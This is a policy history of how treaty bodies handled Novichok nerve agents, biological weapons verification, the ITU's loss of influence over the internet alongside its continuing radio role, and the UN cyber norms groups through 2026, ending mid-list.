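On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In late June a man in a nearby town found a discarded perfume bottle containing the same agent, and his partner, Dawn Sturgess, died after using it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any involvement. The agent was one of the Novichoks, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. It was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals.

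The attack was still illegal. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon if someone uses it to poison people or animals. CBW Events, an independent publication that covers both treaties, pointed this out during the debate on the lists.

Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that they kept quiet while the lists were being negotiated, partly to protect their intelligence sources and partly because a public list would have revealed to other countries that a new class of weapon existed. A former Soviet chemist later described the agents in a memoir. The OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the agents in 2011 but found nothing they could verify.

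Guatemala was the first to raise a change to the lists, in April 2018, according to Alexander Kelle, a researcher who worked at the OPCW until 2019 (*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, 2022). Two weeks later Russia itself asked the director-general to draft one, but a change needs a formal proposal from a member. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one in October. Russia responded on 30 November with five proposals, one covering chemicals the United States had once studied as weapons.

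The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision without blocking it. In February the council voted down the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia dropped the disputed part in September, and on 27 November the conference adopted the joint proposal and the rest of the Russian package together by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helped produce that consensus, since two-thirds of the members could have passed the joint proposal without Russia.

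The director-general reminded members that day that they did not need to ratify the change, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). It took effect for all members on 7 June 2020, twenty months after the first proposal and twenty-seven months after the attack.

Listing the agents gave inspectors something to check, though it did not widen the ban. Until then, a government could make a small amount of a Novichok to test gas masks, a permitted purpose, and tell nobody. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a government must now declare the facility and its location, accept inspections, and give notice before sending any of the agents to another member. It must also report its work on the listed agents every year, both in advance and afterwards. Laboratories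 that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt. The OPCW also added data on the agents to the reference library that its laboratories use to identify samples. Failing to declare a facility is now a breach in itself, so an accuser no longer has to prove what its owner intended.

The new duties were not retroactive, so a government that had already dismantled a facility did not have to declare it. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that in April 2018 Russia had announced the demolition of the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks were first made.

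### Where lists and inspectors fall short

In August 2020, about ten weeks after the lists changed, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW's analysis found another Novichok nerve agent, similar to those on the new list but not on it. Costanzi and Koblentz had already called for more families of chemicals to be added. Kelle concludes instead that no list will ever be complete, and wanted members to reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference, which ended without an agreed final document.

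Neither remedy would have settled the Navalny case. Russia first suggested a visit by an OPCW team, but it never took place. In October 2021 Britain and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia, which replied with a thick bundle of documents that did not answer them. The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another's territory, but none did in its first 25 years. Kelle doubted that such an inspection would prove who poisoned Navalny and expected it to divide the members further.

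Voting made more difference in Syria. The Assad government joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Its forces then kept using sarin and also used chlorine, which is not on the convention's lists because it has so many industrial uses. Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN's investigation in 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the OPCW name those responsible for attacks, and its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several. In November 2023 the members adopted a decision, proposed by 48 countries, to restrict chemical exports to Syria because of its continued possession and use of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2023).

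None of this stopped the attacks while they were going on. But a consensus rule would have let Syria or Russia block any investigation, much as the Soviet veto had protected Sverdlovsk from one.

### Why the biological protocol failed in 2001

The Soviet admission and the discovery of an Iraqi biological weapons programme persuaded most members of the Biological Weapons Convention that it needed a way to check compliance. In 1994 they set up a negotiating group, and by the spring of 2001 its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had a full draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under the draft, governments would declare their most relevant sites, such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would visit some of these sites at random, and members could ask it to investigate suspected violations.

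On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft even with changes. The United States mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. Factories that make vaccines can also make weapons, and a germ-weapons programme can be small enough to hide. A government with a secret programme would leave it off its declaration, and visits that found nothing wrong at its other sites would create false confidence. The United States also had more to expose than any other country, because it had the largest biotechnology industry and a large defensive research programme. Officials feared that visitors would pick up trade secrets or learn where American defences were weak. They also thought that some countries would use the protocol to attack export controls.

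European governments and other supporters replied that nobody had promised certainty. They argued that declarations and visits would force a government with a secret programme to keep a false story consistent for years, and would give others grounds for asking questions. The draft let hosts restrict what visitors saw. Britain, which had a big drug industry, had run trial visits and thought the risks manageable. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits and then rejected them as too weak.

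Both sides could cite Iraq, which hid its biological weapons until 1995 even though UN inspectors there had far wider powers after 1991 than the draft offered. But the inspectors made their breakthrough by comparing records, when they noticed that Iraq had imported far more of some laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used. Declarations would have helped expose similar discrepancies elsewhere. The American doubts about detection were reasonable, but they were a better reason to strengthen the protocol than to abandon it.

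The group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. The other members could have finished the protocol without the United States, as governments had done with the landmine ban four years earlier, but few saw much point in a system that left out the largest biotechnology industry. In December 2001 the United States proposed abolishing the group, and delegates suspended their review conference for a year to keep it from collapsing. From 2003 they met annually to discuss subjects such as laboratory security and disease surveillance, but had no power to make decisions.

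In 2006 members agreed to fund a three-person support unit in Geneva, and they later added a fourth person. The unit organises meetings and collects the yearly reports on laboratories and outbreaks that members have promised since the late 1980s. In many years fewer than half of the members have sent one.

The convention has been of some use. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie points out that biological weapons never became widespread, though many people had feared they would, and gives the convention much of the credit. Its influence is hard to test, because armies had their own reasons to dislike weapons that spread unpredictably. But no government today admits to having biological weapons, though some did before 1972.

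### The working group since 2023

Members broke the deadlock at their review conference in December 2022 by setting up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including scientific developments and "compliance and verification", which had been off the agenda since 2001. The conference encouraged the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible, according to CBW Events, but it was still negotiating in August 2026, after more than fifty days of meetings.

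The group's draft report would create two bodies. One would help members, mostly the poorer ones, to benefit from peaceful biology. The other would review science and report to members every year. Its experts would serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, and it could set up temporary groups on particular subjects. The draft's aims on compliance are more modest than those of 2001. Members would start another open-ended group to discuss verification, but in August they still disagreed about whether its results could be legally binding. The United States questioned the phrase "legally binding", while India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to all members.

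The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, marks text in green when delegates have formally accepted it and in yellow when they have agreed to it only in informal talks. On 17 August Meyer tried to turn the yellow paragraphs green, but there were objections to the first one and to others that delegations had accepted a few weeks before. He sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious". After that, most of the work moved into small groups behind closed doors, and by the end of the week delegates had agreed 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. That figure overstates the progress, because members accept each paragraph on the understanding that they will accept the whole report, so any of them can still reject the green text.

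In the oldest dispute, which is still unresolved, some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological materials or equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes. Meyer also set aside the question of whether the new bodies would have to work by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions, but CBW Events found that the United States held out alone on some points. It opposed letting non-member donors such as the European Union pay into the fund for poorer countries, and the Netherlands replied that it probably would not contribute if the EU could not.

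Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if members cannot agree. Some delegates have begun to privately wonder whether to strengthen controls on biological weapons through another forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has no article on peaceful cooperation to bargain over.

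### What each body has done about AI

The OPCW's scientific advisers had followed AI for years before the director-general gave them a working group on it. The group had fifteen members from universities, industry and the advisory board, and a mandate through 2025. The United States helped fund it and China hosted one of its meetings, despite their rivalry elsewhere. In its final report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March 2026, the group concluded that software that speeds up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the time and expertise needed to make a harmful substance. It added that the usual signs of weapons work may change as laboratories become more automated and people run them remotely.

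Most of its sixteen recommendations concern staff and software. The OPCW should hire data scientists and software engineers, draw up a list of warning signs to help governments recognise misuse, and talk to the companies that sell AI tools for chemistry. It should also use AI to convert members' past and new declarations into searchable data and look for inconsistencies in them, with people checking the results. The OPCW still needs to digitise its archive, so it is some way behind the technology it monitors. But none of these steps requires members to amend the convention, because the general purpose criterion already covers computer-designed poisons. The convention's lists of chemicals are more vulnerable, because a newly designed substance would not be on them, just as the one used on Navalny was not. The group thought that a one-off study could not be enough and asked the OPCW to keep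 the subject under review.

The biological convention has no permanent body that could write such a report. In February 2024, IAP, a network of science academies, brought 38 experts from 32 countries to Trieste to act as a scientific advisory body, with AI as the test topic. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance.

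In the working group, AI has been raised mainly as a reason to complete the group's work. Opening the August session, Meyer cited reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, and warned of a gap between what the technology can do and what governments understand about controlling it. On 7 December 2026, António Guterres made a similar appeal in a video message to the group's final session. He noted that the convention still had no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

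Delegates had until 11 December to agree on the report, which then goes to the next review conference in 2027. Meyer has urged them to write decisions that the conference can put into effect at once. If the conference can only start another round of talks, members may have to wait until the 2032 conference for a science body to begin work.

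## The International Telecommunication Union and the internet, 1988 to 2026

After the 1932 merger, the ITU had rules for every common way of sending messages electronically, and governments could reasonably expect it to have rules for the next one. In the 1980s its committees were writing standards for linking computers. By the early 2000s most computers used standards other than the ITU's, and ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinated their names and addresses. The ITU kept its role in radio, and satellite companies that otherwise have little to do with it still need their governments to register frequencies and orbits there.

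### Sharing the money from international calls

For most of the twentieth century, a ministry or state-owned company ran the telephone network in most countries as a monopoly. An international call used two of these networks, so the two operators provided it jointly. The caller's operator set the customer's price freely. Separately, the two operators negotiated an "accounting rate" for each minute of traffic between them, and the caller's operator owed the other a share of that rate, normally half.

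Suppose two operators agree on an accounting rate of $1 a minute, which they split equally. Customers in country A call country B for ten million minutes in a year, and customers in B call A for six million. A's operator owes $5 million and B's owes $3 million, so A's operator pays the $2 million difference. If each charges its customers $2 a minute, both still make a large profit.

International call rates had little to do with the cost of carrying a call. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 calls at once, but a monopoly had no reason to pass on the savings. High rates suited governments that used telephone profits to subsidise the post or rural lines. They also suited countries that received more calls than they made, because those countries were paid for the difference in foreign currency.

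### Melbourne, 1988

Governments met in Melbourne that December to replace the ITU's separate telegraph and telephone regulations with a single treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations. They disagreed about how much it should cover. The United States had broken up its private telephone monopoly, AT&T, in 1984, and Britain had privatised its operator and licensed a competitor. Both wanted a short text that left companies alone. Many other governments wanted the rules to cover anyone who offered a service across borders, including private data networks.

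The ITU's secretary-general, Richard Butler, put together a compromise of ten short articles. It kept accounting rates as the general method of payment, but Article 9 also let governments authorise "special arrangements", under which companies could make their own deals with foreign partners outside the general rules. Delegates mostly had in mind large firms that leased lines between their offices. Internet companies later used this freedom to lease international lines and exchange traffic on whatever terms they could negotiate.

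Some ITU members still credit the clause with helping the internet to spread, according to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026). It probably did make this easier, although governments that wanted competition would have been unlikely to let the treaty stop them. In any case, the accounting system remained in place, but there was now a legal way around it.

### Callback, competition and internet calls

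The first serious challenge to the accounting rates came from callback services, which needed only a computer and a few telephone lines. A customer in a country with expensive calls dialled a number in the United States, let it ring once and hung up, which cost nothing. A computer there identified the customer, called back and supplied an American dial tone, so the customer could ring anywhere at American prices. The local operator lost the customer's payment for the call, but it still collected its half of the accounting rate because the call now came from the United States.

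The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), allowed these callback services in 1994. ITU members responded that year with a resolution on "alternative calling procedures", and dozens of governments banned callback. The bans were hard to enforce because the companies were abroad and their calls looked like any others. Members were still revising the resolution in 2022, according to the contents list of ITU's *Final Acts of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (2022).

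In February 1997, 69 governments committed at the World Trade Organization, rather than the ITU, to allow competition in basic telephone services. A company could now rent a line between two open markets and carry calls over it without paying the accounting rate, or route calls through whichever third country was cheapest.

American operators sent far more calls abroad than they received, and in 1996 they paid foreign operators more than $5 billion net. An ITU committee had agreed in 1992 that accounting rates should move towards cost, but its members could not agree on how far or how fast. In August 1997, without waiting for an agreement, the FCC ordered American companies to pay no more than 15 to 23 cents a minute, depending on how rich the other country was. Foreign governments and operators complained that one country's regulator was rewriting everyone's contracts, and some operators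 sued. An American court upheld the order in 1999.

Internet calls removed most of what was left of the accounting-rate system, because a call between two computers passes through the network as data and incurs no accounting-rate charge. TeleGeography, a research firm, estimated that people spent 214 billion minutes on international Skype calls in 2013, about 40% of the total for ordinary international calls.

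Callers benefited as international calls went from a luxury to nearly free. Operators in poorer countries lost income, which only some had used to build their networks. Their governments remembered the loss when the ITU next tried to revise the regulations.

### OSI and TCP/IP

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could not easily exchange data because each company had its own protocols, or rules for formatting and sending data. In 1977 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, began work on a common set called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The ITU's standards committee joined the work, and in 1984 the two organisations published the same basic design. It divided communication into seven layers, from the signal on the wire up to applications such as email, and committees began writing standards for each.

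National delegations voted on a draft standard, which had to pass through several formal stages. ITU members normally gave final approval at an assembly that met every four years. Telephone operators wanted a network that set up a path for each connection, as for a phone call, because this kept control in their hands. Many computer makers wanted to send each packet of data separately and leave the checking to the machines at either end. Delegates settled the argument by standardising both designs, along with five versions of the protocol meant to run on top, so two companies could each follow the standard correctly and still make products that did not work together.

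The rival protocols, TCP/IP, came from researchers working for the US Defense Department, which wanted to connect several experimental networks. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the design in 1974, and the department's research network, ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. Because IP only moves packets from one network to another and does not guarantee that they arrive, it was easy to run over any kind of line and to build new services on.

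From 1986 an informal group, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), looked after the internet's standards. Anyone could post a draft or join the debate on the mailing list. Working groups sought broad agreement instead of counting votes, and a protocol could reach the later stages of approval only after at least two independent teams had built versions that worked with each other. David Clark, one of the internet's designers, described the method in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". The IETF's documents were free, while ISO and the ITU sold theirs.

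Most governments expected OSI to become the standard for computer networks. In 1988 the US government ordered its agencies to buy OSI products starting in August 1990, European governments had similar rules, and even the Defense Department planned to switch. But TCP/IP had come free with a popular version of the Unix operating system since 1983, and universities were already using it. Every network that joined made the others more useful. Few OSI products were ready, and the US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

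Government officials as well as engineers contributed to the success of TCP/IP. The Defense Department paid for the design, and the US National Science Foundation made TCP/IP a condition of joining its university network. The engineers also had an easier job than the OSI committees, which had to satisfy dozens of countries and several competing industries from the start. The clearest lesson is the value of testing. The IETF found out early whether a design worked because somebody had to build it first, whereas a committee could approve a standard that nobody had used.

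The ITU kept part of its role in setting standards. Manufacturers still follow its standards for fibre-optic equipment, and the ITU and ISO together developed a widely used form of video compression. Web browsers check a site's identity with a certificate whose format comes from a 1988 ITU standard. The IETF adapted that format for the internet, so even the ITU's successful standards often reached users through another body.

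### ICANN

Two computers cannot share an address, and two organisations cannot share a domain name such as example.com, so somebody has to keep the master lists. For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept them under US government contracts. The company Network Solutions registered names ending in .com, and by the mid-1990s it was making a lot of money from its monopoly.

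The ITU nearly gained a role in managing domain names. In 1996 Postel and the Internet Society, a non-profit body that supports the IETF, formed a committee with the ITU, the UN's intellectual property agency and others. The committee proposed new domain endings and competing sellers, under an agreement that the ITU's secretary-general would hold in Geneva. Many organisations signed it in May 1997. The US State Department complained that the ITU's secretariat had acted without authority from its member governments, and Network Solutions also opposed the plan. The US Commerce Department then published its own plan, which ruled out management by governments or intergovernmental organisations.

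The result was the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), founded in California in September 1998. Its board includes people from the technical community, business and other groups of internet users. Governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board may reject their advice if it gives reasons. The US government had much more power than the others, because ICANN ran the master lists under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which had to approve every change to the root zone, the file at the top of the domain name system.

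### The information society summits

Other governments challenged this arrangement at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, with the ITU as lead organiser. Brazil, China, Iran and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee ICANN. The United States announced in mid-2005 that it would keep its role in the root zone. That September the European Union, until then close to the American position, proposed a new international model for public oversight.

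The compromise at Tunis left ICANN as it was. Governments agreed that business, civil society and technical experts should take part in decisions alongside them, an approach known as the multistakeholder model. They also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that discusses policy but cannot make rules, and called for "enhanced cooperation" between governments, a phrase vague enough for each side to interpret as supporting its position. APC's *The World Summit on the Information Society*, by an adviser to the UN's recent review of the summits, describes intense arguments over the internet and over who should pay for networks in poorer countries. It still calls the summit a turning point and notes that many governments, especially in the global South, found the summit's list of 18 policy areas useful.

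The UN General Assembly completed the WSIS+20 review in December 2025. It made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, but member states disagreed about whether to give governments their own track there. CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that some saw this as a way to deliver the cooperation promised at Tunis, while others feared it would change the nature of the forum. A working group of the ITU Council already discusses internet policy and holds consultations open only to member states, according to *23rd Meeting of ITU Council Working Group on International Internet-related Public Policy* (2026) from RCC, a regional body of mostly former Soviet states.

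### Dubai, 2012

The 1988 regulations did not cover the web, mobile data or companies like Google. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise them. The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the governments would work by consensus.

Europe's large telephone operators wanted companies that send a lot of data, such as video services, to pay the networks that deliver it. Some African and Arab governments liked the idea because it might replace part of the money they had lost on calls. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a draft that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and addresses, and then withdrew it. The treaty included neither proposal.

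The final text was much milder. It told governments to try to prevent spam and improve network security, a subject that UN expert groups were already discussing. A separate, non-binding resolution invited governments to discuss internet policy within the ITU. The chairman asked for a show of support late at night and took the resolution as approved, and several delegations said afterwards that they had not known they were voting. The next evening members argued over a line in the treaty's preamble recognising states' right of access to international telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, and the line passed by 77 to 33 with 8 abstentions. The American delegation then announced that it would not sign.

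Eighty-nine states signed, including Russia, China, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, South Africa and most Arab governments. The 55 that did not sign included the United States, Japan, India, Kenya, Australia and the entire European Union. Some of them declined only because they wanted to consult at home first.

The governments that refused to sign worried more about where the treaty might lead than about any one clause. Stopping spam requires deciding which messages are unwanted, and they feared that some governments would cite the spam clause to justify censorship. They also thought that including even a little about the internet in the treaty would lead to more at the next conference. Many had companies that were doing very well under the existing system.

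The countries that signed replied that the treaty explicitly excluded the content of messages, and that a preamble on human rights addressed the remaining concerns. The line on access mattered to countries such as Sudan and Cuba, where American sanctions had cut people off from online services. Many developing countries also objected to leaving a subject that affected their economies to bodies in which they had little influence.

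The new regulations took effect in January 2015 for the states that had accepted them. The other states stayed under the 1988 text, so two versions have been in force since. The Dubai text made commercial contracts the normal way to pay for international traffic, with accounting rates only as a fallback. The governments most in favor of open markets are therefore still formally under the treaty that treats accounting rates as the general rule, but this has caused them no trouble because their operators ignore it.

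### Who the internet's bodies answer to

In 2005, after a campaign by American conservative groups, the US Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new domain ending for pornographic sites that its board had agreed to in principle. Other governments also had doubts, but only the United States controlled the root zone, so the request gave ICANN's critics a good example of American influence. ICANN rejected .xxx in 2007 and approved it in 2011.

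The strongest version of that complaint no longer holds. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013, ICANN and the other technical bodies called for an end to the special role of the United States. The Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire on 1 October 2016, and ICANN now answers to a set of internet user groups that can remove its board. It is still a California company, subject to American courts and sanctions. But when Ukraine asked it to disconnect Russia's .ru domain after the 2022 invasion, it refused, saying it had to stay neutral.

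The objection about companies has held up better. Anyone can take part in the IETF, but doing so seriously takes time, good English and usually money for travel, and most active participants work for large technology firms. A ministry in a small country may find it easier to send one person to the ITU, where it has the same vote as the United States. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) answers that IETF protocols are voluntary and free, so nobody has to adopt one they dislike. In practice, adoption is less voluntary once every phone and browser uses a protocol.

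China has tried to bring network design back to the ITU. In 2019 Huawei and Chinese state bodies proposed that the ITU work on New IP, a replacement for the internet's basic protocol. They argued that future uses such as remote surgery would need more reliable delivery than IP could offer. European governments and the IETF replied that the existing protocols could be extended, and critics worried that the design would give network operators more control over users. The ITU did not adopt it. Its members could discuss the proposal but had no way to get the world's networks to switch.

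### Why radio stayed

The ITU did much better with radio in the same years. Two transmitters using the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals, and a contract between companies doesn't protect them from a company that hasn't signed it. Each government also decides who may transmit on its territory. Unlike internet companies in 1995, companies that use radio therefore need a government's permission to use a frequency and agreements between governments to protect their signals abroad.

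The rules are in the Radio Regulations, a treaty that divides the spectrum into bands and assigns each to uses such as broadcasting, aviation or mobile phones. Governments revise the treaty at a World Radiocommunication Conference every three or four years, and engineers from ministries and companies study the proposals between conferences. A government that signs a revision applies it provisionally from the agreed date, and is considered to have accepted it after three years of silence. This resembles the tacit acceptance used for shipping.

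Satellite operators also need a place in orbit where their signals will not clash. A company asks its government to file the details with the ITU. The ITU publishes them, and governments with earlier filings can insist on terms. The operator loses its priority if it does not start using the frequencies within seven years.

Filing early is therefore valuable, and governments have abused the filing system. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, claimed sixteen positions over the Pacific in the hope of renting them out. Poorer countries worried that no positions would be left by the time they could afford a satellite, and in 1988 members set aside at least one for every country in certain bands. Large constellations later created another problem, because a company could hold rights for thousands of satellites by launching one. In 2019 members ruled that an operator must launch a tenth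 of its constellation within two years after the seven-year deadline, half within five years and all of it within seven. Speculative filings have continued, including one by Rwanda in 2021 for more than 300,000 satellites.

The 2019 conference also gives some evidence that the ITU's decisions still change what powerful states do. Earlier that year the FCC had auctioned frequencies for 5G phones in a band next to one that weather satellites use to measure water vapour. Meteorologists said the FCC's limit on stray signals was too loose, and the conference adopted a much stricter one. The FCC brought its rules into line in December 2024, which it probably would not have done without the conference.

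The ITU has limited power to enforce its radio rules. Governments elect the twelve members of its Radio Regulations Board, which hears complaints about interference and disputes over the rules. In 2023 Iran complained that Starlink was providing internet access on its territory without a licence. The board agreed that this broke the regulations and asked the United States and Norway, which had filed the satellites with the ITU, to have the service switched off there, but Iranians went on using smuggled terminals. In 2024 the board called on Russia to stop interfering with European satellites, also with limited effect. Most users of the spectrum comply because they want protection from interference, but a state that wants to jam signals or defy another state's censorship can still do so.

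Governments compete for seats on the board. Russia lost its seat in 2022, along with the ITU Council seat that it or the Soviet Union had held since 1947, according to the Russian trade publication ComNews. It tried to regain both in November 2026 and failed. In the board vote, it received 58 votes, against 111 for Azerbaijan's candidate and 70 for Kazakhstan's, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Loses UN Telecoms Agency Leadership Vote* (2026). Diplomats thought Moscow wanted to reduce its isolation as well as gain influence over technology. Russia had also sought seats at the World Health Organization and the Human Rights Council, so its interest in the board was probably not only about radio.

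### Doha, November 2026

Those elections took place at the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November. The conference meets every four years and can change the ITU's basic treaties, strategy and budget. In her opening speech, the secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, urged delegates to help countries deal with technologies that are advancing faster than institutions can adapt, according to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026). Members re-elected her unopposed, with 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

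Delegates first had to decide what to do about the two versions of the regulations. ITU's *Periodic review of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2022), the governing resolution, repeats a line from Dubai describing the regulations as "high-level guiding principles that should not require frequent amendment". Members have nonetheless reviewed them almost continuously, with three successive expert groups holding sixteen meetings between 2017 and January 2026.

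The last of these groups could not agree on whether anyone uses the regulations. European governments asked operators in their region and found none that did. Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and the RCC reported that operators in their region cite the regulations in contracts or apply them indirectly. Both findings may be accurate, since many former Soviet operators still work under agreements between governments. Other members argued that operators rely on the regulations without mentioning them, because the clause on special arrangements lets operators avoid accounting rates.

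Some members also wanted the regulations to cover AI, cybersecurity, satellite constellations and spam, while others thought a treaty too inflexible for such fast-moving technologies. Richard Hill, a former ITU official who took part as an outside member, proposed repealing dozens of obsolete provisions and adding new ones, including a ban on giving AI systems full autonomous control of critical telecommunications infrastructure.

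The group did not reach consensus on any of its four options: drop the subject, drop it until members agree, appoint another group, or call a new treaty conference that could rewrite or abolish the regulations. The RCC wanted the conference. It argued that rich countries were making closed technology agreements among themselves while blocking new rules at the ITU, and that states with no interest in a treaty should not stop the others from improving it. This complaint about procedure is fair, but a third version of the regulations without the United States and Europe would bind few of the companies that its supporters most want to reach.

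Two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to the review resolution, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals would have reopened treaty negotiations or ended the reviews. The Internet Society opposed a new conference because it expected a repeat of the split at Dubai. It also campaigned against compulsory payments for sending internet traffic, an idea that had failed at Dubai, and against giving the ITU more say over internet standards and domain names.

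The outcome on both subjects is not yet public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled these disputes, and that only authorised users can read the provisional texts. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the texts. Members probably did not agree to hold a new treaty conference, since that would have been the biggest news of the meeting. They may well have appointed a fourth expert group.

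Members had less trouble with subjects on which nobody expects binding rules. On AI, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists agreements to promote secure and interoperable use, to support international standards and good practice for more efficient networks, and to help developing countries build skills. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) reports that members also adopted the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. The resolution concerns the radio frequencies and orbits that missions to the Moon will need, which are part of the ITU's traditional work.

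The ITU's prospects in AI standards are less certain. Its standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, and the Internet Society wants the ITU's AI work to stay within its technical remit and not duplicate what other bodies do. The ITU can usefully standardise how AI manages a mobile network, because equipment makers and operators already attend its committees. On AI models themselves, its position is closer to the one it had on OSI in the 1980s, because many governments take part but the leading developers are free to use something else.

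## Cyber operations and the UN expert groups, 1998 to 2026

While ITU members argued over who should run the internet, other diplomats discussed what governments may do to one another through it. Russia raised the subject in 1998 in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, and its draft resolution on information security passed without a vote. Meanwhile, governments learned to use computer networks for spying and sabotage. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI cites a count of more than 250 state-sponsored cyberattacks between 2005 and 2018. Five UN expert groups met between 2004 and 2017, and two ended without a report.

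### How an expert group works

A Group of Governmental Experts is a small committee that the General Assembly sets up by resolution to study one subject for a fixed period. The Secretary-General chooses the member states, taking regional balance into account, and each sends one expert, usually a diplomat. The five permanent members of the Security Council have had seats in every group on cyber security. The experts usually meet in private for four one-week sessions and adopt their report by consensus, so any one of them can block it, as any delegation can in the weapons talks in Geneva. If they agree, the Assembly normally welcomes the report and urges all states to follow it.

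Producing rules through a UN expert group is quick compared with making a treaty. The General Assembly called for the fourth cyber group in December 2013, its experts first met in July 2014, and they finished their report in June 2015. The Assembly endorsed the report that December, two years after the mandate, and no government had to ratify it. But the rules are voluntary, and most UN members had no part in writing them.

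The table lists the UN bodies alongside some of the large cyber operations of the same years. The bodies' sizes and results up to 2017 come from *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

| Years | Body | Result | Operations in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group, 15 states | No report | |
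| 2009–10 | Expert group, 15 states | Report | Stuxnet, found June 2010 |
| 2012–13 | Expert group, 15 states | International law applies | |
| 2014–15 | Expert group, 20 states | Eleven norms | Ukraine power cut, December 2015 |
| 2016–17 | Expert group, 25 states | No report | Second Ukraine power cut, December 2016; NotPetya, June 2017 |
| 2019–21 | Expert group, 25 states, and a working group of all members | Two reports | SolarWinds, found December 2020 |
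| 2021–25 | Working group of all members | Report; permanent body agreed | Viasat, February 2022 |

### From no report to eleven norms

A Russian diplomat, Andrey Krutskikh, chaired the 2004 group. Its members could not agree on whether to discuss the content carried over networks or only the networks themselves. Russia and China regard hostile political content as a threat to their security, and Western governments feared that a rule against it would justify censorship. According to HCSS (2021), a research centre in The Hague, the permanent members of the Security Council disagreed about the direction of the report, and few other governments were interested. More governments became interested after the spring of 2007, when attackers flooded the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries with traffic for weeks during a dispute with Russia.

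The next group agreed in July 2010 on a short report that mostly recommended more talks, including on norms for protecting critical infrastructure. A month earlier, a security company in Belarus had identified Stuxnet, a program that had made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Researchers and journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which both had experts in the group. Neither country has admitted responsibility.

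In 2013 the experts agreed in their report that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do with computer networks. Russia had argued for years that the subject needed a new treaty. After the report, governments could no longer easily claim that there were no rules, though the argument over a treaty continued.

The 2015 group, whose members included Russia, China, the United States and Israel, went furthest. Its eleven norms appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Three of them call for restraint: states should not damage critical infrastructure, should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful operations. The other eight are mostly about good housekeeping and cooperation:

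- work together on security and prevent harmful practices
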